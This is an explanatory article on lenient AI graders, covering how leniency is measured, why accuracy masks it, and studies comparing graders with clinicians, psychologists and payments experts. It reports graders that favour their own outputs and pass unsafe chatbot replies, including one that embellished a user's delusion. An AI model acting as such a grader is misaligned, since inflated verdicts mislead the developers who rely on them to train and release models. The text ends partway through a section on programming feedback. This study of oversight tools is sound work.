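# Lenient AI Graders and Their Effect on AI Training and Release Decisions

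## What AI graders do and how leniency is measured

An AI grader is an AI model that scores or accepts the output of another AI model. Most graders are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and other chatbots. A developer gives the grader a task, a response to that task and marking instructions, and the grader returns a verdict, often with a written explanation. Researchers also call a grader an "LLM judge", an "autorater" or a "verifier". Developers use the verdicts to compare models, to train them and to help decide which to release.

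A grader is lenient if it gives higher scores, or accepts more outputs, than qualified human experts do on the same outputs, and strict if it does the opposite. A grader that passes 95% of a model's answers is not lenient if experts would pass the same 95%. How much leniency matters depends on what the developer wants to know. A grader that overrates two models by the same amount is often still good enough for choosing between them, but a lenient grader is not good enough for deciding whether a model's medical advice is safe to give patients.

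### Forms of verdict

In the simplest grading task, pairwise comparison, the grader receives a question and two answers and picks the better answer or declares a tie. These verdicts rank the answers but don't show how good either one is, so a wrong answer can still win if both are wrong. A grader that only compares answers therefore cannot be lenient in the sense above, because it gives no rating that could be too high.

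Many uses of AI graders need a judgment of how good each response is on its own. *RealMath-Eval*, a 2026 study of how well AI models grade mathematical reasoning written by people, lists reward modelling, rubric-based grading and feedback to students among these uses. The grader may give each response a score, say from 1 to 10. Where a task has a known right answer, the grader can instead compare the response with that answer and accept or reject it. *CompassVerifier* (2025) describes a model trained to do this, both for evaluation and for rewards in training.

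For longer and messier work, developers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for the grader to check the response against. In *Rubricon* (2026), a paper on writing rubrics automatically, the grader sees the response and a single criterion, but not the original task. It returns 1 if the response meets the criterion and 0 if not. A program then combines these scores into one score for the whole response.

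The criteria usually carry weights, and some rubrics include penalties. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, had native speakers write such rubrics for questions about Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. One question asked for the colloquial names of the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar banknotes. The rubric offered 37 points: ten for each name, eight for explaining that the names come from the colours of the notes, and nine for staying on the subject and using natural dialect. One model's response earned none of these points and lost 26 for six errors, such as giving the name for 250 dinars as the name for 25,000. It therefore scored −26 out of 37, or −70.3%. A grader can be lenient on such a rubric by ticking a criterion that the response does not meet, or by overlooking an error that the expert penalised.

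### Where graders sit

AI graders now work at several points in a model's oversight pipeline, the chain of checks that runs from training through evaluation to release and monitoring.

In evaluation, a developer runs a model on a set of prompts, the grader marks the responses, and the share that pass becomes the model's result. In training, the grader's score can serve as the reward. The grader scores the outputs of the model being trained, called the policy, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Graders are also used at the release gate, a check that a model or an output must pass before anyone uses it. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Meta, lists "release decisions" among the things that graders' measurements feed directly. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*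 (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes gating of single outputs, in which graders filter candidate responses in real time and pass on the best one.

When a grader wrongly passes a bad output, it inflates the score in an evaluation, or lets the output through if the grader is being used as a gate. In training, the mistake rewards the model for bad work, and the model may then produce more of it.

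Developers use AI graders mainly because people are slow. Feng and colleagues timed 20 graduate-level researchers comparing pairs of answers. Each comparison took an average of 7.3 minutes when the answers differed clearly in quality and 10.4 minutes when they were close. At the faster rate, a training run that needed 100,000 comparisons would take about 12,000 hours of expert time, or roughly six people working for a year. Grading against a rubric is no quicker. For *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) spent about 500 person-hours on yes-or-no labels for 2,458 pairs of output and criterion, or about 12 minutes a label, including checking. Some of the outputs were records of AI agents writing software, which averaged 49,400 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Labels also go out of date as new models appear. When Jain,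 Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, added five models to an existing set of labelled feedback on students' programs, the labelling took an estimated 200 person-hours.

### Measures of leniency

For graders that give scores, the natural measure of leniency is signed bias, which is the grader's mean score minus the experts' mean score on the same outputs. A positive value means the grader is lenient. Abdoli and colleagues computed it for five graders on up to 302 responses, which human experts had scored at 36.2% on average. Four graders were lenient, by 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points. The fifth, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, was slightly strict, at −1.1 points.

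Signed bias leaves out random error because scores that are too high cancel out scores that are too low. A grader that scores half of the outputs ten points too high and the other half ten points too low has a signed bias of zero. Abdoli and colleagues therefore also reported the average gap between grader and expert, ignoring its direction. Grok 4.3, from xAI, had the smallest signed bias of the four lenient graders (+2.0) but the largest average gap of all five graders (13.0 points), so it was more erratic than lenient. Claude Opus 4.7, from Anthropic, had a smaller average gap (11.4) but a larger signed bias (+6.1).

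Social scientists have long distinguished systematic error, which makes a measurement invalid, from random error, which makes it unreliable. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) applies this distinction to AI graders. Random errors tend to cancel when a developer averages over many outputs, but leniency does not because it is systematic, so a larger test only measures the same inflated score more precisely.

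Several other faults resemble leniency, or get mixed up with it:

- Inconsistency. Feng and colleagues showed graders the same two answers in both orders. On difficult pairs, even Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 failed to keep to one preference in nearly a quarter of cases.
- Central tendency, the habit of avoiding both ends of the scale, which *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) examines in clinical scoring. A grader with this habit overrates poor work and underrates excellent work, so it will look lenient on a weak set of outputs and strict on a strong one.
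- Preference for long text. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, padded 23 answers by repeating their lists in other words. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, GPT-4 only 8.7%.
- Preference for the grader's own text. Zheng and colleagues saw hints of it but had too little data to settle the matter. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports both this preference and the one for long text in newer graders that handle images as well as words.

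Leniency concerns the overall level of a grader's marks, not which outputs it favours, such as long ones or ones it wrote itself. A grader could prefer long answers and still mark everything more harshly than an expert would. Leniency and this preference overlap when every output in a test is long, because the preference then raises all the scores.

All of these measures need a human reference, and the choice of reference can change the result greatly. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, took 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had each rated. The same AI grader's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's ratings correlated at above 0.6 with those of the rest of the crowd, so the crowdworkers were not simply guessing. Narayanan measured correlation,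 not leniency, but a signed bias also depends on the panel. Abdoli and colleagues found that their Egyptian experts marked more leniently than their Iraqi ones, and only one expert graded each response, so some of the gap between graders and experts may come from the experts. Chehbouni and colleagues doubt that human ratings, as researchers usually collect them, are a valid standard at all. That criticism is fair for vague qualities such as "fluency", but it has less force when the question is whether a program runs or a date is right.

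### Why accuracy can hide leniency

When the verdict is accept or reject, two rates describe a grader. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of good outputs that it accepts. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of bad outputs that it rejects. The false positive rate, the share of bad outputs that it accepts, is 1 minus the TNR. A lenient grader has a low TNR.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, can't replace both rates because it can be high even when a grader accepts most bad outputs. For example, a grader with a TPR of 0.96 and a TNR of 0.25, close to what Jain and colleagues found for graders of programming feedback, might judge 1,000 outputs, of which 925 are good and 75 are bad. It would accept 888 of the good outputs (0.96 × 925) and about 56 of the bad ones (0.75 × 75), so it would report a pass rate of 94.4% when the true rate is 92.5%. Its accuracy would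 be 90.7%.

Although both numbers look respectable, this grader is less accurate than one that accepts everything without reading it, which would be right 92.5% of the time. Suppose the original grader now judges a weaker model, only half of whose outputs are good.

| | 925 of 1,000 good | 500 of 1,000 good |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted | 888 | 480 |
| Bad outputs accepted | about 56 | 375 |
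| Pass rate reported | 94.4% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy of the grader | 90.7% | 60.5% |
| Accuracy of accepting everything | 92.5% | 50.0% |

The same grader now overstates the pass rate by more than 35 points. It was just as lenient in the first test, but that test had so few bad outputs that the leniency barely affected the measured pass rate.

Collot and colleagues give the general rule. If a share *g* of the outputs is good, the reported pass rate is

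TPR × *g* + (1 − TNR) × (1 − *g*).

With the rates above, the pass rate is 0.75 + 0.21*g*, so a model that produced only bad outputs would still get a pass rate of 75%. The grader shrinks every difference between models to 0.21 of its true size (this factor, TPR + TNR − 1, is Youden's J). The true difference between the two models in the table is 42.5 points, but their measured pass rates differ by 8.9.

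By this formula, the grader reports a pass rate that is too low once more than about 95% of the outputs are good. At 99% good, it reports 95.8%, because it wrongly rejects more good outputs than it wrongly accepts bad ones. A grader can therefore have a signed bias near or below zero and still miss three in four bad outputs. A developer who wants to know how a grader will treat bad work has to look at its TNR.

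The problem arises in practice. Collot and colleagues describe two graders that searched 1,000 labelled responses for safety violations. Of these responses, 83 contained a violation. The first grader missed 20 and the second missed 36. The second still had the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, because it raised fewer false alarms on the 917 harmless responses. Choosing by accuracy would therefore have meant picking the more lenient grader. Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of TPR and TNR and does not depend on the mix of good and bad outputs. The first grader's balanced accuracy is 0.81 and the second's is 0.75. The grader in the worked example scores 0.605 in both columns of the table, while a grader that accepted everything would score 0.5.

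### From agreement to leniency

Early results encouraged people to trust AI graders. Zheng and colleagues had six chatbots answer 80 questions and collected about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters 85% of the time, and the voters agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, these rates fell to 66% and 63%. The paper's summary, that strong graders achieve "over 80% agreement" with human preferences, helped make the method standard.

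These were agreements about which of two answers was better, so they could not have revealed leniency. A smaller test in the same paper came closer to measuring it. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten mathematics questions, showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct in 14 of the 20 trials. That number fell to 3 when they first had GPT-4 solve the problem independently and put its solution in the prompt.

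Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, then looked for the fault directly. They chose a task on which people rarely disagree, marking short answers to trivia questions against a list of correct ones. Their human markers matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time. Nine models answered 400 questions, and thirteen graders, two of them simple text-matching programs, marked the answers. GPT-4 Turbo and Llama-3 70B, a model from Meta, were among the best graders. Both caught nearly all answers that named the wrong person or thing. They did much worse with incomplete answers, such as a list of Tudor monarchs that gave "Edward" for "Edward VI". These were wrong under the guidelines for human markers, but GPT-4 Turbo rejected only 34% of them and Llama-3 70B only 23%.

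Thakur and colleagues called this "a tendency toward leniency" and tried to measure it. They assumed that a grader gives the right verdict with some fixed probability and otherwise says "correct" with probability *P*+. For most graders *P*+ was well above one half, for example 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama-3 70B and 0.99 for the older Llama-2 70B. Under this assumption, a grader inflates the average score only if *P*+ exceeds the true share of correct answers, which here was about 70%. GPT-4 Turbo's *P*+ is just below that share, and its average scores were about one point below the human ones. Llama-3 70B overrated the nine models by 2.7 points on average. The estimate fails for at least one grader. JudgeLM, a model trained specifically for grading, has a *P*+ of only 0.19, which should make it strict, but it overrated eight of the nine models.

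A grader and experts have rank agreement if they put models in the same order, and absolute agreement if they also give them the same scores. In the same study, Mistral 7B, a small model, overrated all nine models, by 10 points on average and by as much as 18. But its ranking of them had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking, as high as GPT-4 Turbo's. Mistral 7B would therefore have been nearly as good as a human marker for ranking the models, but badly misleading for deciding whether any one of them was good enough to use.

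Later studies have found leniency in many newer graders, but far from all, and it can vary with the task. Peng and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 was strict when grading records of coding work and more lenient with research reports. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) points to AI graders that give student essays lower marks than people do.

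## Comparisons with experts in health care, finance and other high-stakes fields

Researchers and developers already use AI graders in fields where a bad answer can hurt someone. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 134 studies that used them in medicine. In 54 of these studies, the graders assessed AI support for clinical decisions, mostly in diagnosis, screening and mental health.

If graders were most lenient where the stakes are highest, that would be a strong reason not to use them there. Several teams have compared graders with clinicians, psychologists and payments specialists, but most report only signed bias or agreement, both of which are averages. Averages can hide rare, serious errors. If one reply in a hundred is dangerous and a grader gives all such replies full marks, its mean score on a 5-point scale rises by at most 0.04 points, which nobody would notice. How often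 graders pass replies that experts consider dangerous therefore has to be measured separately, and only a few researchers have done so.

### Replies to people seeking mental-health support

*When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared expert and AI ratings of replies in 1,000 single exchanges from three counselling datasets. Each exchange had ten replies to the person asking for help, one from a human and nine from AI models. Three experts with psychiatric training rated the replies from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, without knowing the source of each reply. Four AI graders rated the same replies. The experts produced 70,000 ratings, as did each grader. Badawi and colleagues dropped each grader's ratings of its own replies to keep self-preference out of the comparison.

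The table gives the experts' approximate mean for each quality and the signed bias of each grader.

| Quality | Experts' mean | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.7 | +0.25 | +0.77 | +0.49 | +0.44 |
| Informativeness | 4.0 | −0.10 | +0.46 | +0.12 | −0.14 |
| Relevance | 4.5 | +0.05 | +0.39 | +0.40 | +0.43 |
| Safety | 4.7 | +0.12 | +0.22 | +0.21 | +0.25 |
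| Empathy | 4.0 | +0.64 | +0.82 | +0.70 | +0.58 |
| Helpfulness | 3.9 | +0.43 | +0.67 | +0.75 | +0.47 |
| Understanding | 4.5 | +0.03 | +0.35 | +0.40 | +0.30 |

Twenty-six of the 28 biases are positive. Empathy has the largest bias for every grader except Gemini, which overrated helpfulness slightly more. The graders still ranked the sources of the replies on empathy much as the experts did. Badawi and colleagues measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement. For empathy, it was 0.84 to 0.91 for rank agreement but only 0.29 to 0.50 for absolute agreement.

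On safety, the graders' biases were only +0.12 to +0.25, but the experts' mean was already 4.7 out of 5, so no grader could exceed it by more than about 0.3 points. o4-mini's bias was nearly 90% of that maximum, and GPT-4o's and Gemini's were about three quarters. On empathy, where the maximum was a full point, the same three graders' biases were between 58% and 78% of it. Relative to the maximum, these three were about as lenient on safety as on empathy, or more so. For safety, o4-mini deducted an average of 0.03 points per reply, compared with the experts' 0.28. Since the ratings are whole numbers, o4-mini gave less than full marks to at most one reply in 30.

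Rank agreement on safety was also poor, from 0.26 for o4-mini to 0.69 for Claude. Badawi and colleagues suggest that judging safety may take expertise that the graders lack. That may be right, but another explanation is that the graders had little difference to detect. The experts' average safety scores for the nine AI models ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, compared with 3.07 to 4.51 for guidance. The estimates are also imprecise because each one is based on nine average scores. For o4-mini, the 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 0.70.

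Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *aipsy-judge*, attribute AI graders' most generous marks, those for empathy, to the graders' training. Developers train chatbots on human approval, and people approve of warm replies, so a model trained to produce warmth may score it as empathy. The study's rubric allowed no more than 3 out of 5 for hollow validation, but in the cases of greatest disagreement, the graders gave 4 or 5 where a psychologist gave 1 or 2. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash overrated empathy by 0.59 points and GPT-5.4 Mini by 0.28. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, underrated it by 0.25, although it presumably had similar training. The explanation is plausible, but Keeman and Keeman did not test it by training a grader differently.

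### Assessments of payments risk

Card networks sort merchants into more than 800 categories, from grocery stores to dating services, and some categories bring far more fraud and disputed payments than others. Wang, Wang and colleagues at Visa (*Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, 2026) asked five AI models to describe five levels of merchant risk and to name three example categories for each. Each model then graded all five texts, including its own. The rubric covered accuracy, quality of reasoning, consistency, completeness and practical use. Twenty-six payments professionals applied the same rubric on a 10-point scale, without knowing which model had written which text.

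The graders scored the texts 0.46 points higher than the experts did on average, and 23 of the 25 pairings of grader and text had a positive bias. When Wang and colleagues hid the models' names from the graders, the average gap fell only to 0.43 points, so favouritism towards known names explains very little of the leniency.

Wang and colleagues also looked at how each model graded its own text. The table compares each model's score for itself with the average from the other four graders and the average from the experts.

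| Author of the text | Own score | Other graders | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.08 | 9.39 | 8.88 |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.80 | 9.13 | 8.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.34 | 8.57 | 8.20 |
| Grok 4 | 9.08 | 8.37 | 8.05 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 8.52 | 8.31 | 7.73 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude scored their own text about 0.3 points lower than the other graders did, which put their self-scores closer to the experts' scores. The other graders overrated GPT-5.1's text by 0.32 points, so its self-score, which was 0.33 points lower, almost exactly matched the experts' score. They overrated Claude's text by 0.51 points, and Claude's lower self-score removed more than half of that excess. These were the two most accurate self-scores, but a developer who compared graders only with one another would have judged them too harsh and raised them, making them less accurate.

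The table supports a weaker claim than Wang and colleagues' conclusion that the self-critical models are the realistic ones. Claude and Grok both gave themselves 9.08. Claude appears realistic and Grok self-flattering because the experts rated Claude's text 0.83 points higher than Grok's. A grader that gave everything about 9 would look realistic about good work and lenient about poor work. There is some evidence that Claude was the stricter grader, since it also scored GPT-5.1's text 0.33 points below the other graders' average. However, five texts are too few to cleanly separate how strict a model is from how well it writes.

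The experts' scores are an imperfect standard here too. Wang and colleagues checked the five models' risk levels against four years of transaction data, and GPT-5.1 came fourth, although the experts had ranked its text second. Some models put merchants with low actual risk in the highest risk level, and an average score for a whole text doesn't show whether a grader noticed such an error.

### Answers to clinical questions

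Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, found both leniency and strictness in the grading of a single set of answers. Community health workers in Rwanda wrote questions they might ask a clinical support tool, and five AI models and local clinicians answered them. Six Rwandan general practitioners with three to five years of experience then rated about 3,000 answers to 524 questions on 11 criteria, using a scale from 1 to 5. Two doctors rated each answer independently, then discussed any scores more than a point apart.

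Williams and colleagues gave five graders the same rubric and fitted a statistical model to all the ratings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's odds of giving a rating above any given level were 5.8 times the doctors' odds. GPT-5 was much stricter than the doctors, with odds a third of theirs. Gemini was lenient on eight of the 11 criteria, and GPT-5 was strict on eight. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the doctors overall, with odds 0.88 times theirs.

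Williams and colleagues called a grader equivalent to the doctors on a criterion if there was at least a 95% probability that its expected score was within 0.2 points of theirs. Claude met this standard on four of the 11 criteria. Google's medical model MedGemma met it on three, GPT-5 on two, Gemini on one, and the open model GPT-OSS on none.

Every grader was too lenient on one criterion, which measured how far an answer avoided bias over age, sex, ethnicity or income. The doctors saw such bias in some answers, but the graders gave virtually all of them full marks. Even GPT-5 did this, though it was generally strict, so a grader's overall leniency or strictness is a poor guide to how it will treat a particular fault.

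Most of the graders, with the exception of GPT-5, were also too lenient about irrelevant material, which is consistent with their tendency to rate longer answers higher. When an answer was one standard deviation longer, the odds of a higher rating rose 3.4-fold for Gemini and 2.6-fold for Claude, but only 1.2-fold for GPT-5 and for the doctors. This tendency may partly explain Gemini's leniency, but Claude also strongly favored longer answers and showed almost no overall leniency.

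The effect of language differed between graders. When answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English, MedGemma was more lenient, and its average distance from the doctors' scores grew by 0.24 points. GPT-5 was stricter, and its distance grew by 0.12 points.

These results are much worse than OpenAI's for HealthBench, a set of medical conversations for testing chatbots. Williams and colleagues note that GPT-4.1 matched physicians there on all 34 criteria OpenAI examined. In HealthBench, physicians had written criteria for each case, such as naming a drug and its dose, and the grader decided only whether the answer met them, whereas the Rwandan rubric applied the same general questions to every answer. Williams and colleagues think the rubric could account for much of the difference, which seems likely, though the studies also differed in graders, doctors and setting.

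Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, used a task with much less room for interpretation: 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards that German medical students use for their state examination. Five AI models answered each question, usually in a word or a short phrase. Ten physicians marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise. All ten marked the answers to a core set of 200 questions. Two physicians marked each of the rest, and the tenth stepped in when they couldn't settle an answer. Incomplete or vague answers counted as incorrect, such as "fat-soluble vitamins" where the correct answer was vitamin K.

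Nine graders then marked all 19,000 answers. Philipp and colleagues measured agreement on the core questions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The best grader, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 0.694 against the physicians' majority verdict. Individual physicians averaged 0.709 against the majority of the other nine. The second-best grader, GPT-5.4 Mini, reached 0.616, and the weakest, the small model Gemma 3 4B, reached 0.327.

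On this task, the best grader was about as good as one more physician. But kappa treats wrong acceptances and wrong rejections alike, so it cannot show whether the remaining errors were lenient. These answers would have been a good test of leniency because many of them were wrong. According to the physicians, the five models got between 18% and 66% of the questions right.

#### Self-preference

Philipp and colleagues looked for self-preference in the five graders, out of nine, that had also written answers. They compared each model's verdicts on its own answers with those of graders from other model families. Four models accepted their own answers 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points more often than those graders did. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, accepted its own 4.4 points less often. Most graders also favoured answers from other models in their own family.

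Effects of this size could change a ranking. The two best models in the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Nano, were 9.4 points apart by the physicians' count. However, the effects are measured against other graders, and the Visa results show how misleading that baseline can be. If a model accepts its own answers more often than other graders do, it may be too lenient, or the other graders may be too strict.

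Other medical comparisons disagree about how common self-preference is. Keeman and Keeman found that Gemini 2.5 Flash rated replies from its own family almost a point higher, on a scale from 0 to 5, than GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did. Those two graders were slightly harder on their own families. In *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026) had three larger graders score diagnoses of South African hospital patients and found no reliable preference for diagnoses by models from the grader's own company. Their largest estimate was 0.04 points on a 5-point scale. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Belmadani, El Khettari and colleagues found that graders' verdicts on French medical answers depended on which model had written the answer. Self-preference varies by grader and task, but it is common enough that developers should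 check for it.

#### Abstention

Philipp and colleagues told both the physicians and the AI graders to abstain when they lacked the knowledge to judge an answer. The physicians abstained more often as questions got harder, with the median physician abstaining on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Seven of the nine graders abstained on about 0.5% of answers or fewer. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two that agreed best with the physicians, never abstained.

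A grader that always gives a verdict can still be strict, since it can reject answers it is unsure of. But its doubtful verdicts look the same as its safe ones, so a developer cannot use abstentions to pick out the answers a physician should see. More abstention would help only if the graders abstained on the answers that need a physician's review. The two graders that abstained most, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, agreed least with the physicians and abstained about as often on easy questions as on hard ones.

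### Dangerous cases that graders miss

Keeman and Keeman come closest to measuring both average bias and missed danger. They wrote 20 scenarios in which a conversation with a chatbot gradually becomes riskier, and collected 3,000 replies from three companies' models. AI graders from the same three companies scored each reply on measures including how well it handled a crisis, how safe its advice was, and whether it discouraged unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The graders also recorded whether the conversation contained a crisis. One psychologist scored a sample of the replies, 173 of which had complete scores from all three graders.

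The psychologist saw a crisis in 12 of the 173. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed two of these, and GPT-5.4 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed three, so by this measure Gemini was no worse than GPT-5.4 Mini at spotting danger. GPT-5.4 Mini raised 5 false alarms, Gemini raised 8 and Claude raised 15.

Gemini was lenient when it scored how the chatbot responded to danger. On the roughly 11 replies that the psychologist scored for crisis handling, Gemini's scores averaged 1.89 points higher than the psychologist's on a scale from 0 to 5, while GPT-5.4 Mini's averaged 0.11 lower and Claude's 0.40 lower. In one scenario, a user was holding blades. The chatbot answered warmly but did not offer crisis services or try to involve a parent who was there, and Gemini gave the reply 5 out of 5 for crisis handling. Testing only whether the grader detects crises would have missed this fault.

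Across all 3,000 replies, Gemini also failed far fewer than the other graders did. It failed 9.7% of the replies to a crisis, against 26.7% for GPT-5.4 Mini and 30.8% for Claude. On dependence, Gemini failed 5.4%, GPT-5.4 Mini 28.6% and Claude 19.5%. Keeman and Keeman treat Gemini as the outlier that misses bad replies. The psychologist's few scores support this view for crisis handling, but less clearly for dependence. There, Gemini was 0.49 points more lenient than the psychologist, while GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude were 0.64 and 0.53 points stricter, so all three were off by about the same amount.

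The psychologist's scores call for some caution. He worked for the Keemans' laboratory, helped to design the rubric, and admitted to being lenient about medical advice that doesn't name a dose. The graders scored one reply about coming off an antidepressant 1 or 2, but he gave it full marks. Keeman and Keeman later trained their own grader on scores adjusted using his judgments, and they report that it catches 92% of crises. They have an interest in that result, and ratings from a second, independent psychologist would make it much more convincing.

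Rouillard and colleagues counted missed dangers in real hospital cases. Panels of two specialists first diagnosed each of 300 patients, then scored 330 other diagnoses, most of them by AI models, for accuracy, reasoning and safety. Three AI graders, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, scored the same 330 diagnoses using the panels' own diagnoses as a reference. All three were stricter than the panels on average.

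Strict graders can still pass dangerous work. Rouillard and colleagues counted a severe error when a specialist panel scored a diagnosis 1 or 2 out of 5 for safety and another rater scored it at least three points higher. The severe error rate was 3.2% for o3, 5.3% for Claude and 7.4% for Gemini, which fits three to seven misses among about 95 dangerous diagnoses. A second set of specialist panels, working from the same limited information as the AI graders, had a rate of 16.7%. That rate is based on only a handful of cases, because these panels re-scored 30 diagnoses and only some were dangerous.

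The definition of a severe error also favours strict graders. Where the panel gave a 2, only a 5 counts as a severe error, and these graders rarely gave a 5. A grader could have raised a dangerous diagnosis from 2 to 4, rating it fairly safe, without adding to the count. The low rates are encouraging, but they partly reflect the graders' strictness.

At least one grader made a severe error on each of eight diagnoses. In one case the panel was at fault, because it had marked a diagnosis down for omitting tuberculosis although the diagnosis included it. In another, the panel had considered the patient's age, which the graders weren't given. A third case is the only one of these three that looks like ordinary leniency, because a grader approved of the final diagnosis but overlooked the danger of the incorrect list of possible diagnoses made at admission.

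Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, tested whether AI graders can recognise bad replies to people with psychosis. They turned 16 published case descriptions into messages, collected replies from four chatbots, and asked seven yes-or-no questions about each reply. Clinical psychologists and psychiatrists helped write the questions, but the two people who answered them had no clinical training. The study therefore does not compare AI graders with clinicians, despite the words "Clinically-Validated" in its title.

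Against those two people's agreed answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a kappa of 0.75, and the Chinese open models Qwen and Kimi had 0.68 and 0.56. Agreement varied greatly by question. Gemini matched the people perfectly on whether a reply failed to recommend professional help, which takes little interpretation. On whether a reply embellished the user's delusion, the majority vote of the three graders had a kappa of only 0.34. Such replies can do real harm. When one user believed that hostile green shadows were trying to take away magical powers, a chatbot suggested building a protective barrier against them. Reese and colleagues do not separate missed embellishments from false alarms, so the low kappa shows that the graders are unreliable on this question but not that they are lenient.

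### Whether leniency rises with the stakes

If leniency rose with the stakes, graders would overrate medical and financial work more than low-stakes work. To make the biases comparable, the table gives each as a percentage of the scale's full range. For the two mental-health studies, it gives each grader's average bias across all criteria. The first two rows come from studies described in the previous section.

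| Task | Comparison | Grader bias, % of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Thakur and colleagues | −1 to +10 (three of thirteen graders) |
| Questions on Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic | Abdoli and colleagues | −1 to +7 |
| Payments risk | Wang and colleagues | +5 (average of five graders) |
| Mental-health support | Badawi and colleagues | +5 to +13 |
| Conversations that become risky | Keeman and Keeman | −12 to +12 |

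Leniency does not rise steadily with the stakes. Graders within one study differ as much as the studies differ from each other. The Rwandan study, which has no comparable percentage, included one very lenient grader and one very strict one, and the graders of South African hospital diagnoses were all strict. A developer would learn more about the likely bias from knowing the grader than from knowing the field, but even the grader is an unreliable guide. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most lenient grader in Rwanda but stricter than the specialists in South Africa, where it had their diagnoses as a reference.

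Comparisons within a single study are fairer, because the graders, experts and outputs stay the same while the criteria change. They don't show a link between grading errors and the stakes either. Badawi and colleagues' graders were most generous about empathy and helpfulness. In Rwanda, graders did worst on demographic bias, which can be serious, and irrelevant content, which usually isn't. On crisis handling, the riskiest criterion in Keeman and Keeman's rubric, one grader was extremely lenient and the other two were slightly strict. The concreteness of the criterion seems to matter more. Graders do well when they check for something definite, such as a referral or a specific medical term, and worse when they judge warmth or an unstated prejudice.

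This evidence is too weak to rule out a link between stakes and leniency. The studies differ in their graders, experts and rubrics, and none varied the stakes while holding the rest constant. Leniency may also be harder to detect in high-stakes tests. In a set like Badawi and colleagues', few chatbot replies are plainly unsafe, so the signed bias stays small even if a grader accepts them all. To find out whether graders are more lenient about dangerous work, researchers would need to have experts label enough of it and then report the share that each grader accepts. Of the comparisons with qualified experts described here, only Rouillard and colleagues' (about 95 dangerous diagnoses) and Keeman and Keeman's (12 crises) come close to doing that.

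## Comparisons with experts on work that is right or wrong

False acceptances are easiest to count when every output is either right or wrong, as with a comment that claims to identify a mistake in a student's program, or an AI agent's attempt to rename a file. Experts can label each output as valid or invalid, and researchers can count the invalid ones that a grader accepts. Ratings of qualities like empathy are harder to interpret, because a grader that gives 4 where an expert gives 3 may be lenient or may just read the scale differently.

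These tasks also produce plenty of bad work to test graders on. A study of programming feedback has 453 invalid comments and one of computer-use agents has 579 failed runs, whereas the South African hospital study had about 95 dangerous diagnoses. Proofs are a mixed case because they can be partly right, and much of the leniency found in proof grading concerns partial credit.

### Feedback on students' programs

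Jain and colleagues started with 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. An AI model corrected each program and commented on particular lines to help the student. Human experts then labelled all 5,973 comments from six such models, counting a comment as valid even if it was redundant. Of the 453 invalid comments, 362 made a wrong suggestion and 91 referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

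Fourteen models, including those six, graded the comments. Each grader received the assignment, the student's program, the corrected version and the test results, and was instructed to find the student's mistakes before judging any comment. Even with this help, most graders rejected fewer than 25% of the invalid comments, while accepting more than 96% of the valid ones.

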